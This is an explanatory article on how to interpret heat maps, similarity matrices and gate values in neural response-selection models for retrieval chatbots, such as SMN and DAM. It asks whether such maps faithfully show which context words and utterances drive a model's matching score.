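# Reading which context words and utterances drive a neural dialogue matching model's score

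## The response-selection task and what a map of the context shows

Response selection is the task of choosing, from a set of ready-made responses, the one that best continues a conversation. A retrieval-based chatbot does this by searching a store of human-written responses for a handful that might fit, then sending the one with the highest score. The score comes from a matching model, a neural network that takes the conversation so far and one candidate response and returns a single number. From about 2017, researchers who built these networks also made maps of conversations, colouring the words or turns by some value inside the network, and used them to argue that the network picks out the parts that matter.

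Wu, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential Matching Network*, illustrate the task with an exchange about drumming. A chatbot says it will hold a drum class in Shanghai. The person asks whether there are coaches to help with practice, the chatbot confirms that there are, and the person asks, "Can I have a free first lesson?" One candidate response is "Sure. Have you ever played drum before?" and the other is "What lessons do you want?" The second would be a natural reply to the last turn alone, but it fails because words two and three turns earlier already show that the person wants drum lessons.

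In most of this literature, the context s is the conversation so far, a sequence of utterances u1 to un, where an utterance is one speaker's turn. The matching model computes a score g(s, r) for a candidate response r. Each training pair of a context and a response is labeled 1 if the response is proper and 0 if it is improper, and training adjusts the network until its scores are close to the labels.

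Sometimes the right response depends on a single word in the context. *Dialogue History Matters! Personalized Response Selection in Multi-turn Retrieval-based Chatbots* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a support chat in which someone with a slow laptop asks what desktop software to use. The right response recommends xfce4, which appears only once in the context, in a list of four options. Li and colleagues expect the other words to outweigh it. A reliable map of which words drive the model's score would show whether they do.

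### Test sets and the R10@1 measure

Three data sets recur in this work. The oldest is the Ubuntu corpus, introduced in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) and extracted from chat rooms where users of the Ubuntu operating system help one another. It holds about 930,000 two-person conversations, with just under eight turns on average. For the test set, Lowe and colleagues paired each context with the utterance that actually came next and with false responses drawn at random from other conversations, so no hand labeling was needed. The usual measure is R10@1, the share of test contexts for which the model ranks the correct response first of ten candidates, which would be 10% for random guessing.

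Wu and colleagues built the Douban corpus to bring the task closer to that of a working chatbot. They took 1,000 test conversations from a Chinese social network, used the search engine Lucene to retrieve ten candidates for each from an index of 15 million microblog posts and replies, and had three people judge every candidate. After they dropped the conversations whose candidates were all wrong or all right, 667 remained. Some of these have several correct responses. R10@1 measures the share of the correct responses that the model ranks first, so it cannot exceed 0.33 when there are three, and Douban figures look low even for good models.

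The E-commerce corpus, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Multi-turn Conversation with Deep Utterance Aggregation*, contains customer-service conversations from the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Its false responses also come from Lucene, with the last utterance and five keywords from the context as the query. (The review by Boussaha, Hernandez and colleagues (2019), *Deep Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems*, lists it among the randomly sampled sets, but Zhang and colleagues' own description of the corpus is the better authority.)

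Whether false responses are random or retrieved matters a good deal when interpreting a map. A response from a random conversation is usually about something else, so comparing its vocabulary with the context's is often enough to reject it. A retrieved response is chosen because it shares vocabulary with the context. Wu and colleagues report results for TF-IDF, a simple formula that scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Its R10@1 is 41.0% on Ubuntu, where false responses are random, and 9.6% on Douban, where they are retrieved and TF-IDF does no better than guessing. The two corpora also differ in language and subject, so the way false responses are chosen may not explain the whole gap.

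Lowe and colleagues already proposed, as a next step, harder false responses that resemble the true one. Boussaha and colleagues call random sampling a "very naive approach" that may distort both training and evaluation. A search engine returns candidates like "What lessons do you want?", which a random draw almost never produces. Even Douban's training data pair each true response with a random false one, so the network trains on few examples of the distinction needed in the drum example.

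### Three families of matching model

All the networks start by looking up a word embedding for each word. This is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (200 in Wu and colleagues' network). Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. The dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, serves as a measure of their similarity.

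An embedding is the same wherever the word occurs. To take account of order, many of the models use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that works through a sequence one step at a time and carries along a vector known as the hidden state. At step i it computes a proposed new state h̃ᵢ from the current word and the old state, and mixes the two:

hᵢ = zᵢ ⊙ h̃ᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) ⊙ hᵢ₋₁

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and zᵢ is the update gate, a vector of values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. A gate value near 1 replaces the corresponding entry of the stored state with new content, and a value near 0 leaves it almost unchanged. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an older, related design with different gates.

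Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, so 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the model has two outputs, "fits" and "does not fit", the share for "fits" can serve as the matching score. When softmax produces weights over words or utterances, a larger weight for one means smaller weights for the others.

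**Dual encoders** process the context and the response separately. In Lowe and colleagues' version, one recurrent network reads the whole context, up to 160 words, and a copy with the same parameters reads the response. Their final hidden states, now called c and r, summarize the two texts. The score is σ(cᵀMr + b), where the matrix M and the number b are learned and the sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Mr can be read as a prediction of the context from the response, which the dot product with c compares with the actual context. This design reached 60.4% on the original Ubuntu data with an LSTM and 40.3% with a plain recurrent network. Lowe and colleagues attributed the lower score to the plain network's difficulty with long contexts. The model never compares individual context words with individual response words, so it contains no table of word pairs to draw.

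**Models that match each utterance first** were designed to avoid that single summary. Wu and colleagues argue that a network which compresses the context before processing the response will lose details whose importance depends on the response. Their sequential matching network (SMN) compares the response with each utterance separately and stores the comparisons in similarity matrices, which hold one number for each pair of a context word and a response word. Another network condenses each utterance's matrices into one vector, and a GRU combines these vectors in the order of the conversation before the model computes the score. Zhang and colleagues' model uses the same design and adds weights that favour some words and utterances over others. These models gave researchers the most to visualise, because their matrices, gates and weights all correspond to recognisable words or turns.

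**Cross-encoders** join the context and the response into one input. Most use BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text. Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, set out the standard form: an opening marker, the utterances in order, a separator, the response and a closing separator, up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, BERT recomputes each token's vector as a weighted sum over all the tokens, and these weights are called attention weights. The score is σ(wᵀx + b), where x is the final vector of the opening marker and the model learns w and b. Context and response words can influence one another in every layer, which makes the model strong. But the model also has many attention weights, and none is an obvious choice for the map.

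Whang and colleagues collected results for all three families. R10@1 rises from each family to the next on every data set. The TF-IDF row comes from Wu and colleagues, who did not have the E-commerce corpus.

| Model | Ubuntu | Douban | E-commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word overlap) | 0.410 | 0.096 | – |
| LSTM dual encoder | 0.638 | 0.187 | 0.365 |
| SMN | 0.726 | 0.233 | 0.453 |
| BERT cross-encoder | 0.820 | 0.279 | 0.641 |

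Higher scores do not show what the models rely on. Whang and colleagues found that a BERT-type model tends to rank a response on a related topic above the true next utterance.

### Present uses of matching models

Most chatbots now generate their responses with a large language model (LLM), and matching models are mostly used elsewhere in the system, with retrieval a major use. An LLM that answers from a company's documents first needs the right passages, and *τ-Knowledge* (2026) describes this arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, as ubiquitous in enterprise applications. *The 3rd Place Solution of CCIR CUP 2025* (2025) describes a common two-step design in a system for multi-turn legal conversations, in which a dual encoder narrows a huge collection to a set of candidates and a cross-encoder reranks them for the LLM. The dual encoder comes first because it needs less computation.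 As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a system can store a dual encoder's vectors and reuse them, whereas a cross-encoder needs a full run for every pair. *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025* (2025) follows the same sequence of retrieval, reranking and generation for conversational search.

Reranking helps in these systems but still leaves many errors. In the customer-service system of *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a cross-encoder raised the mean reciprocal rank of the right help entry (the average of 1 divided by its position) from 0.5532 to 0.7181. The top entry was then correct in about 56% of cases, and having an LLM choose among the candidates raised this to about 81%.

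A model built for another setting can make results worse. *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a popular cross-encoder for web search lowered the share of correct first results from 0.701 to 0.633 on questions about past conversations, though the test covered only one such model in one pipeline. Modern retrievers also have a weakness like the one in the drum example. *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (2025) reports that developers typically train them on isolated pairs of query and passage, which limits how well they handle conversational context.

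Some recent systems also still select among whole responses. *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) compares a purpose-built selection model with Gemma 4 E2B-it, an LLM that received the conversation and the candidates as text. The purpose-built model scored higher, but long candidate lists may have biased the LLM's choices, and the result does not generalize to LLMs as a whole. Other systems write several responses and then choose one. The chat system in *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (2025) uses an evaluator LLM to choose, while *EmoStance* (2026) appends each sampled response to the conversation and scores its emotional orientation, a narrower criterion than general fit.

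Dialogue evaluation uses much the same scoring. *BoK* (2025) notes that most reference-free metrics treat evaluation as classification and use the classifier's score as the result. *PMIScore* (2026) contrasts true context-response pairs with randomly sampled ones, as Lowe and colleagues did. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) still uses the Ubuntu corpus with random false responses.

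### Three claims that a map may carry

Suppose a map of the drum conversation shows "drum" in a dark colour. The most modest claim we can make is that some number inside the network is large at that word, which is true if the code is correct. Wu and colleagues make this kind of claim in the caption to their map of a conversation about unzipping files: "Darker areas mean larger value."

A stronger claim is that the score g(s, r) depends on the word, meaning that changing the word would change the score. One could test this by replacing "drum" with "piano" throughout the context and checking whether the score of "Have you ever played drum before?" falls. The dark colour does not guarantee that it will, because later parts of the network may shrink a large value to nothing or amplify a small one.

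A claim about reasoning concerns how the network gets from the context to the score, and evidence that the score depends on a word is compatible with quite different accounts of this. The network may connect the "lesson" of the last turn with the drum class of the second and so treat the choice of lessons as settled. But the correct response also repeats the word "drum", so the score of a network that only counted shared words would fall in the piano test too.

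Authors often move within a sentence or two from describing attention weights to claiming that a model detects relevant context. In *Learning to Detect Relevant Contexts and Knowledge for Response Selection* (2025), a map shows the attention weight that a model gives to each utterance of a conversation about films. The third and sixth utterances, which concern films, receive high weights, and the case study concludes that the model "can properly detect the relevant parts of the dialogue context." The map shows that the weights agree with a reader's sense of relevance, but not whether the score would drop without those two utterances.

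In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision. They argue that human judgement can measure only the plausibility of such claims, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

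A map can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, but no map would show anything about how the model decided.

They also concede that there is no standard definition of a model's "reasoning process", and they expect any explanation to differ from the model on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies. They therefore want faithfulness judged by degree, which may vary with the model, the task and the kind of input. These working definitions are still in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both terms and the graded view, and insists that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Comparing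 an explanation with a reader's expectations does poorly by that standard. If the film map had put its highest weight on an irrelevant utterance, one could have blamed the model for attending to the wrong thing and kept full confidence in the map.

Heat maps also assume that the parts of an input contribute to the decision independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse. It is doubtful for conversations. In Wu and colleagues' example, the word "drum" occurs in the second and third utterances. If either occurrence is enough to support the right response, deleting one will barely change the score. A test that removes one word at a time would then rate both occurrences as unimportant, even though removing both would sharply lower the score.

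## Similarity maps between context words and response words

The sequential matching network computes two similarity matrices for every utterance, and Wu and colleagues published pictures of both for one conversation. How much a reader can learn about the score from these pictures depends on how the network computes each cell's value and then uses it.

### From word pairs to a matching vector

Let aᵢ be the embedding of the i-th word of an utterance and bⱼ that of the j-th word of the response. The first matrix, M1, contains their dot products:

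M1[i, j] = aᵢᵀbⱼ

Each cell depends on two words and nothing else, so "files" and "directory" produce the same number wherever they occur.

The second matrix, M2, takes account of word order by comparing GRU states. Let pᵢ be the hidden state after the i-th word of the utterance and qⱼ that after the j-th word of the response. Then

M2[i, j] = pᵢᵀ A qⱼ

where A is a square matrix that the network learns in training. Wu and colleagues describe M2 as matching segments, because pᵢ summarises everything up to the i-th word. A row label in a picture of M2 therefore names only the last word of a segment. In "how can unzip many rar files", the row for "rar" reflects all five words from "how" onwards, and a dark cell in that row does not tell us which of them made it dark.

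M2 is also a similarity map only in a loose sense. Training can produce any A that improves the ranking, whether or not it gives similar states high values. For example, if A swaps the two entries of a vector, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) get a value of 1, while (1, 0) paired with itself gets 0.

Next, a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design best known from image recognition, treats M1 and M2 as two channels of one picture. A filter covers a window of three rows by three columns in both matrices. It multiplies each cell by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and replaces a negative result with 0:

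F[i, j] = max(0, Σ W1[s, t] · M1[i+s, j+t] + Σ W2[s, t] · M2[i+s, j+t] + b)

The sums run over the nine positions in the window. SMN has eight such filters, and each one produces its own table F. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each three-by-three window of F:

P[i, j] = max F[i+s, j+t]

Finally, the network joins all the pooled values into one list x and computes the matching vector v = Wx + c, where W and c are again learned. The later layers receive only this vector's 50 entries from the word-by-word comparison of this utterance with the response. A second GRU combines the vectors of the successive utterances. Wu and colleagues also drew this GRU's gates. In the simplest variant, the score comes from the GRU's last hidden state alone.

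### The published map of the unzipping conversation

The conversation comes from the Ubuntu test set. One user asks how to unzip many rar files (compressed archives) at once, and another replies that bash, a command-line program, can do this. The first user asks "Okay how?", the second asks whether the files are all in the same directory, and the first confirms that they are. The correct response is "then the command glebihan should extract them all from/to that directory", where "glebihan" looks like a user name.

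According to Wu and colleagues, the model recognises "unzip", "rar" and "files" in the first utterance as important words, and "command", "extract" and "directory" in the response carry them into the matching. They call the third utterance, "okay how?", almost useless and say that the model extracts little information from it. The longer journal article, *A Sequential Matching Framework for Multi-Turn Response Selection in Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019), describes the M1 matrix for that utterance as "almost blank" and attributes this to the utterance's lack of important information. It adds that M2 highlights segments such as "unzip many rar" and complements M1. Its abstract calls the models interpretable based on such visualisations.

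The first utterance shares no word with the response, so TF-IDF would find no match between them. Dark cells between "unzip" and "extract" mean, by the definition of M1, that the embeddings relate these two different words.

When a word occurs in both an utterance and the response, its cell in M1 is the dot product of the word's vector with itself. This equals the square of the vector's length, so it is never negative. The fourth utterance shares "the", "all" and "directory" with the response. The network may have relied as much on these shared words as on "unzip" and "extract", a possibility the commentary does not discuss.

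These observations come from a single example in the Ubuntu test set, which has about 50,000 contexts, and the model ranked the correct response first in that example. Wu and colleagues also describe cases that the model got wrong, but they published no map for any of them.

### Vector length and the darkness of a cell

A dot product grows with the lengths of the two vectors as well as with the agreement between their directions. Suppose that embeddings had two entries instead of 200, with these values:

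- unzip = (2, 1)
- okay = (0.2, 0.1)
- extract = (1.5, 1)

The dot product of "unzip" and "extract" is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. For "okay" and "extract" it is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. On a map, the first cell would be dark and the second nearly blank. This difference comes entirely from the vectors' lengths, because the vector for "okay" is the vector for "unzip" divided by ten and points in the same direction. The cosine, which is the dot product divided by both vectors' lengths, measures only direction and is 0.99 for both pairs.

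Vector length can even reverse the order of two words. A word with the vector (4, −1) would have a dot product of 5 with "extract", so its cell would be darker than the one for "unzip", even though its cosine with "extract" is only 0.67.

The map represents the network accurately, because SMN uses dot products and its filters receive the difference between 4 and 0.4. But the explanation that Wu and colleagues give for the blank matrix is open to question. If training has given "okay" and "how" short vectors, their rows will be pale against almost any response. The blank matrix would then reflect how the network treats these two common words in general, and would be little evidence of whether "okay how?" mattered at this point in this conversation. Drawing the cosines beside the dot products, or drawing the same rows against several other responses, would separate the two explanations.

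Similarly, some of the paleness in M2 could come from the shortness of "okay how?". The GRU's state is zero before the first word, so the state after that word is only the proposed new state multiplied by gate values below 1. The state then has only one more word over which to grow, though the learned matrix A may compensate for its small values.

A single number per word pair also doesn't show what the two words have in common. If the vectors for "drum" and "piano" have the same length, the pairs drum–drum and piano–piano produce the same value in M1, and later layers can't distinguish them from that value alone. Larger embeddings helped SMN only slightly: R10@1 on Ubuntu was 0.715 with 50 entries, 0.718 with 100 and 0.723 with 200. A related model that keeps whole vectors for its comparisons rose from 0.698 to 0.733 over the same range. Wu and colleagues suspect that dot products may discard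 what the extra entries contain.

### What the filters do with a dark cell

A dark cell need not raise the score. For example, a filter with weights of −0.5 on M1, weights of 0 on M2 and a constant b of 1 outputs 1 over a blank window. If one M1 cell in that window has the value 4 instead, the sum is −2 + 1 = −1, which the network replaces with 0. This filter therefore responds to the absence of a match. Whether losing that response helps or hurts the candidate's score depends on later weights in the matching vector, the second GRU and the final step, any of which can also be negative. The blank matrix for "okay how?" could contribute to the score in the same way, but checking this would require the learned filters, which the published map does not show.

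Pooling then discards most of what the filters produce. If its windows do not overlap, eight of every nine values disappear. Two dark cells close together may therefore count for no more than one, which matters for conversations that mention the same thing twice. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *A Sequential Matching Framework for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots*, the preprint of the journal article, acknowledge the effect themselves. When several words in an utterance are important, they write, max-pooling selects only the top one, and they give this as one reason why the sister model does better. (Strictly, pooling keeps one value per window and filter, so words far apart can both survive.)

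Complete maps of M1 and M2 for all utterances have an advantage over most pictures of a network's interior. In the variant that uses only the last state, they capture all of the text's influence on the score. The matching vectors depend only on M1 and M2, the second GRU receives only the matching vectors, and the score depends only on that GRU's last state. Two contexts that produced identical matrices with a response would therefore get the same score.

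Another variant, SMN-dynamic, lacks this property. It takes a weighted sum of the second GRU's states and computes the weights partly from each utterance's final hidden state. That state comes directly from the words, so the text can affect the score without passing through the matrices. Accuracy on Ubuntu rises only slightly, from 0.723 to 0.726. Wu and colleagues do not specify which variant produced their map.

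The bottleneck guarantees that the evidence is somewhere in the matrices, but it doesn't show where. For the unzipping conversation, M1 and M2 each have 374 cells across the five utterances. Replacing "unzip" with another word would change 11 cells in M1, one for each word of the response. In M2 it would change 121 cells, in the row for "unzip" and the ten rows below it, because the GRU carries the change forward. The score depends on all these changes together after filtering and pooling, so the colour of the cell for "unzip" and "extract" is a poor guide to how much the replacement would change the score.

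### Ablations of the matching layer

An ablation removes or replaces part of a model and measures how much worse the model performs. Wu and colleagues ran several ablations on the last-state variant. The last row of the table comes from their main comparison, where they joined all the utterances into one long text and applied the same matrices and filters to it.

| Version of the model | R10@1 on Ubuntu |
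|---|---|
| Full model, last state only | 0.723 |
| M2 only | 0.715 |
| M1 only | 0.704 |
| Second GRU replaced by a simpler network | 0.716 |
| Matrices replaced by a neural tensor network | 0.661 |
| Utterances joined into one text | 0.656 |

The neural tensor network compares one vector for the whole utterance with one vector for the whole response, so it never compares individual words. The 6.2-point drop amounts to about 3,100 of the 50,000 test contexts. Wu and colleagues take this drop and the map as evidence that word-by-word matching plays a key role and preserves the important information in each utterance-response pair.

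A network with the layer of similarity matrices ranks responses better than one without it, including on Douban (0.236 against 0.201). When all the utterances are joined together, the model still compares every context word with every response word, but it does slightly worse than the neural tensor network. The advantage therefore seems to depend on both the matrices and a separate comparison for each utterance.

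M1 and M2 also provide much of the same information. Removing M1 lowers performance by 0.8 points and removing M2 lowers it by 1.9, so either matrix alone provides most of the benefit of both. With only M1, the network receives nothing about the text except a table of dot products for each utterance, yet it scores 0.704, compared with 0.638 for the LSTM dual encoder.

None of these figures supports an interpretation of a particular cell. The full model could reach 0.723 by relating "unzip" to "extract", by detecting repeated words such as "directory", or by a mixture that varies between conversations, and an average over 50,000 contexts cannot distinguish these possibilities. The comparison is also between two separately trained networks, because a neural tensor network has to learn its own weights before anyone can measure its accuracy. It therefore measures what a design can learn without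 the matrices, which may not reflect how much the original network relied on them.

### Twelve matrices per utterance in the Deep Attention Matching Network

Later models kept the matrices and added to them. Boussaha and colleagues describe one that gives the filters a third matrix, built from statistics on which words tend to occur together in outside question-and-answer data. *Multi-Turn Response Selection for Chatbots with Deep Attention Matching Network* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Deep Attention Matching Network (DAM), which replaced SMN's first GRU with five layers of self-attention, the same kind of weighted sum over words that BERT uses.

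Each layer works in the same way. For a given word, the network takes the dot products of its vector with the vectors of all the words, divides them by √d (where d is the length of the list of numbers in each vector) and turns them into attention weights with softmax. It adds the weighted sum of the vectors to the word's own vector, rescales the result, passes it through a small network and rescales it again. Let Uˡ[k] be the vector for the k-th word of the utterance after l layers and Rˡ[t] that for the t-th word of the response. At level 0 these are the plain embeddings. At every level the model computes a matrix of dot products, the self-attention match:

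Mself[k, t] = Uˡ[k]ᵀ Rˡ[t]

At level 0 this has the same form as SMN's M1. For the second kind of matrix, each text first attends to the other. The model recomputes every utterance vector as a mixture that includes the response's words, recomputes every response vector with the utterance's words, and takes dot products between the new vectors Ũˡ[k] and R̃ˡ[t]:

Mcross[k, t] = Ũˡ[k]ᵀ R̃ˡ[t]

With six levels (0 to 5) and two kinds of matrix, each word pair has twelve numbers. DAM stacks the matrices of all the utterances into a three-dimensional block, and its filters cover neighbouring utterances as well as neighbouring words. The score depends on the text only through this block, so DAM also has a bottleneck, though a much wider one.

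The maps come from a conversation about finding out which packages are installed on a system. The other user recommends dpkg, the Debian package manager, and the response begins "No clue what do you need it for" and later mentions reassurance. The conversation's four utterances produce 48 matrices. Zhou and colleagues drew four of them, all for the first utterance: the self-attention match at levels 0, 2 and 4, and the cross-attention match at level 4. They also drew some of the attention weights that produced the vectors.

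Zhou and colleagues report that at level 0 the important pairs are nouns and verbs on similar topics, such as "package" and "packages". By level 4, pairs like "do" and "what" become more important. They attribute this to the attention weights, which show that the vector for "do" draws on much of "no clue what do you need package manager" and the vector for "what" draws on "what packages are installed". In the cross-attention match, "reassurance" and "its" get larger values than in the self-attention match, and the high values are concentrated in a few segments. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these segments probably capture structure that spans the two texts.

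If the explanation for "do" is right, a level 4 cell labeled "do" and "what" compares two mixtures of many words, so its darkness is weak evidence about those two words in particular. Deleting "packages" from the utterance might change the cell more than deleting "what" would. The same reservation applied to M2, but less strongly. Each state there covers only the words up to its own position, while here every vector can draw on the whole text.

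As a side effect, the rescaling gives the vectors from level 1 upwards roughly the same length, apart from any adjustment the network learns, so the darkness of a cell at those levels depends mostly on the vectors' directions. Differences in length remain a problem only at level 0, as with "unzip" and "okay". This makes the levels hard to compare, because the change from nouns at level 0 to pronouns at level 4 could be partly due to the removal of length differences.

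Zhou and colleagues also applied softmax to the matrices before drawing them, to bring out the dominant pairs. The filters receive the values without softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between values, so a cell of 4 comes out about 37 times as large as a cell of 0.4, and a cell of 14 has the same ratio to one of 10.4. A matrix in which everything matches well can therefore produce the same picture as one in which almost nothing does. If the highest cell is drawn in black, the picture always has at least one dark cell and can't look blank as SMN's matrix for "okay how?" did.

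Zhou and colleagues also claim more in their caption than Wu and colleagues did in theirs. They write that the deeper the colour, "the more important this grid is", but they report no test of that importance for any cell.

Their ablations again test whole groups of matrices. On Ubuntu, the full model reached an R10@1 of 0.767, compared with 0.736 using only the level-0 vectors and 0.752 using only those from the last level. The self-attention matches alone gave 0.741 and the cross-attention matches alone 0.749. The deeper levels therefore help, and the results fit the claim that the two kinds of matrix are complementary. But they don't show whether matches between pairs like "do" and "what" contribute to the gain. The level-0 model already beats SMN-dynamic's 0.726 without the deeper vectors that the discussion of "do" and "what" relies on.

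### A correct and an incorrect response side by side

*Constructing Interpretive Spatio-Temporal Features for Multi-Turn Responses Selection* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows similarity maps for both a correct and a wrong response, so readers can see whether the two differ. Its spatio-temporal matching network treats each turn of a conversation like a frame of a video. Several layers of a bidirectional GRU, which reads text in both directions, produce a vector for each word. At every layer, the model computes dot products between utterance and response vectors and divides them by √d to keep them from growing too large. It then stacks the resulting matrices in the order of the turns and applies three-dimensional filters to extract the features for the score.

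The example involves vlc (a media player), wma (an audio format) and drm (digital rights management, a form of copy protection). In the first-layer matrices for the correct response, Lu and colleagues see "vlc" and "wma" matched with "drm". They report that the incorrect response has "no correlation" with the context and so little matching. In the second layer, "wma patch" matches longer stretches of the response, including "nasty nasty standard drm". They say the third layer tends towards a sentence's topic and more abstract meaning, but they don't name any words that would let a reader check this. They conclude that the model has good interpretative ability and can pick out important words and sentences.

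Comparing the maps for a good and a bad response to the same context is clearly better than reading one map alone. This model learns by comparing the scores of all the candidates for a context, so the maps should show what separates a good response from a bad one. The comparison also partly addresses the concern about vector length. If the rows for "vlc" and "wma" are dark against one response and pale against another, long context vectors alone cannot be the cause, although the response vectors may still differ in length.

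The comparison proves less if the incorrect response is easy to reject. Boussaha and colleagues list this version of the Ubuntu corpus among those with randomly drawn incorrect responses, which a model can often reject by vocabulary alone. The map could therefore come from a model that does little more than detect a shared topic.

The accuracy figures are stronger evidence for using matrices than the maps are. A version that compared only the final hidden states of each utterance and candidate ranked the correct response first among 100 candidates in 38.3% of cases. Adding matrices with two-dimensional filters and a GRU, in the style of SMN, raised this to 45.5%, and three-dimensional filters raised it to 50.3%. The last two versions both use word-by-word matrices but process them differently, so the gap of nearly five points measures the effect of processing that a picture of the matrices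 doesn't show.

A harder comparison would use a wrong response on the same topic, such as one that Wu and colleagues describe in their error analysis. In a Douban conversation, someone refuses to buy a pair of jogging shoes because they are fake, and the other person asks whether that is the only reason. SMN ranked first the reply "It is not a fake. I just worry about the date of manufacture", which contradicts what the speaker has just said. If the Chinese original repeats the word for "fake" as the translation does, the M1 cell that matches the two occurrences contains the squared length of the word's vector, as it would for a reply that agreed. The "not" has its own column in M1 and leaves that cell unchanged. M2 could register the negation, since the GRU processes "not" before "fake", but the ranking suggests that this was not enough. Zhou and colleagues found similar contradictions among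 100 of DAM's serious errors. In such cases, a map could be dark everywhere a reader would expect even though the model chose the wrong response.

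## Gates and weights that rank the utterances

SMN compares the response with each utterance and produces one matching vector of 50 numbers per utterance, v₁ to v₅ in the unzipping conversation. Its second GRU processes these vectors in conversation order and combines them into a hidden state. At each step, the update gate sets how much new content replaces the stored state, so a map of the gate's values looks like a ranking of the utterances.

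Wu and colleagues published such a map beside their similarity matrices. They consider u₁, the question about unzipping many rar files, crucial, and say that nearly all the information from it and the response flows into the hidden state. They call the other utterances less informative and say the gates for these are almost "closed", which preserves the information from u₁ until the final state. In the longer article, they report similar gate values for the sister model, which produces its matching vectors with attention weights instead of similarity matrices.

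### From gate values to shares of the final state

An utterance's gate value controls how much of its content enters the state, but every later step then overwrites part of what the state holds. Applying the GRU equation three times, from a starting state of zero, gives

h₃ = z₃ ⊙ h̃₃ + (1 − z₃) ⊙ z₂ ⊙ h̃₂ + (1 − z₃) ⊙ (1 − z₂) ⊙ z₁ ⊙ h̃₁

For a conversation of n utterances, the new content h̃ᵢ of utterance i therefore enters the final state with the coefficient

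zᵢ × (1 − zᵢ₊₁) × (1 − zᵢ₊₂) × … × (1 − zₙ)

The table shows the coefficients for five utterances when each gate is simplified to a single number, first with later gates set to 0.1 and then to 0.3.

| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate values | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coefficients in the final state | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gate values | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
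| Coefficients in the final state | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

With later gates of 0.1, the content of u1 has almost six times the coefficient of u5, as Wu and colleagues' reading requires. If the later gates were 0.3, the map would still show one dark utterance and four pale ones, but u5 would have the largest coefficient, and the coefficients of the last four utterances would total 0.76, compared with 0.22 for u1.

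u1 outweighs u5 until the later gates reach about 0.26. In a conversation of ten utterances, the most that SMN accepts, u1 passes through nine later steps, and the last utterance outweighs it once the later gates reach about 0.17. Describing the gates as "almost closed" is therefore too vague to settle which utterance dominates. A reader needs the gate values or, better, a map of the coefficients, which anyone with the gate values could draw.

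(SMN fills up shorter contexts with zeros to a length of ten. If these empty utterances follow the real ones, they shrink all five coefficients by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.)

### Limits of the coefficients

Even the coefficients only roughly indicate how much each utterance affects the score. The gate is a vector of 50 values, so each entry of the state has its own set of coefficients, and one entry may preserve u1 while another holds mostly u5. The network's final step multiplies the entries by learned weights. If the entries that preserve u1 have weights near zero, u1 will hardly affect the score, however dark its gate is.

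The new content, h̃ᵢ, also varies in size. Its entries lie between −1 and 1, and a coefficient of 0.59 on a value of 0.01 adds less to the state than a coefficient of 0.10 on a value of 0.5.

A deeper difficulty is that the new content does not come from one utterance alone. The GRU computes it as

h̃ᵢ = tanh(W vᵢ + U (rᵢ ⊙ hᵢ₋₁))

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, W and U are learned matrices, and rᵢ is the reset gate, a second vector of values between 0 and 1. Unless the reset gate is close to 0, the new content at u5 includes information from u1 to u4, and its coefficient of 0.30 overstates what u5 contributes by itself. Wu and colleagues drew the reset gate too in the longer article, but their explanation concerns how far the update gate opens.

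The update gate depends on both the stored state and the current matching vector, so a closed gate at u4 could mean either that u4 is uninformative or that the state already contains what u4 would add. In u4 of the unzipping conversation, the speaker asks whether the files are all in the same directory, and the word "directory" also appears in the correct response. If removing u1 caused the gate at u4 to open, redundancy would be the better explanation.

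The first gate might be open in any conversation, because the state before u1 is zero. An open gate therefore overwrites nothing, while a closed one loses most of the utterance's content. In Wu and colleagues' example, the most useful utterance also comes first, so the map cannot show whether the gate is open because the utterance is useful or because it is first. Averaging the gate value at each position over the whole test set would show how much of the pattern is specific to this conversation.

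A second gate map has the same problem, and for this one the comparison is available. *Utterance-to-Utterance Interactive Matching Network for Multi-Turn Response Selection in Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (Gu, Ling and Liu, 2019) introduced U2U-IMN, a model that divides both the context and the response into utterances. About 30% of the responses in the later version of the Ubuntu corpus contain more than one utterance. One variant of the model uses an LSTM to combine the response's utterances, and the LSTM's input gate controls how much new content enters.

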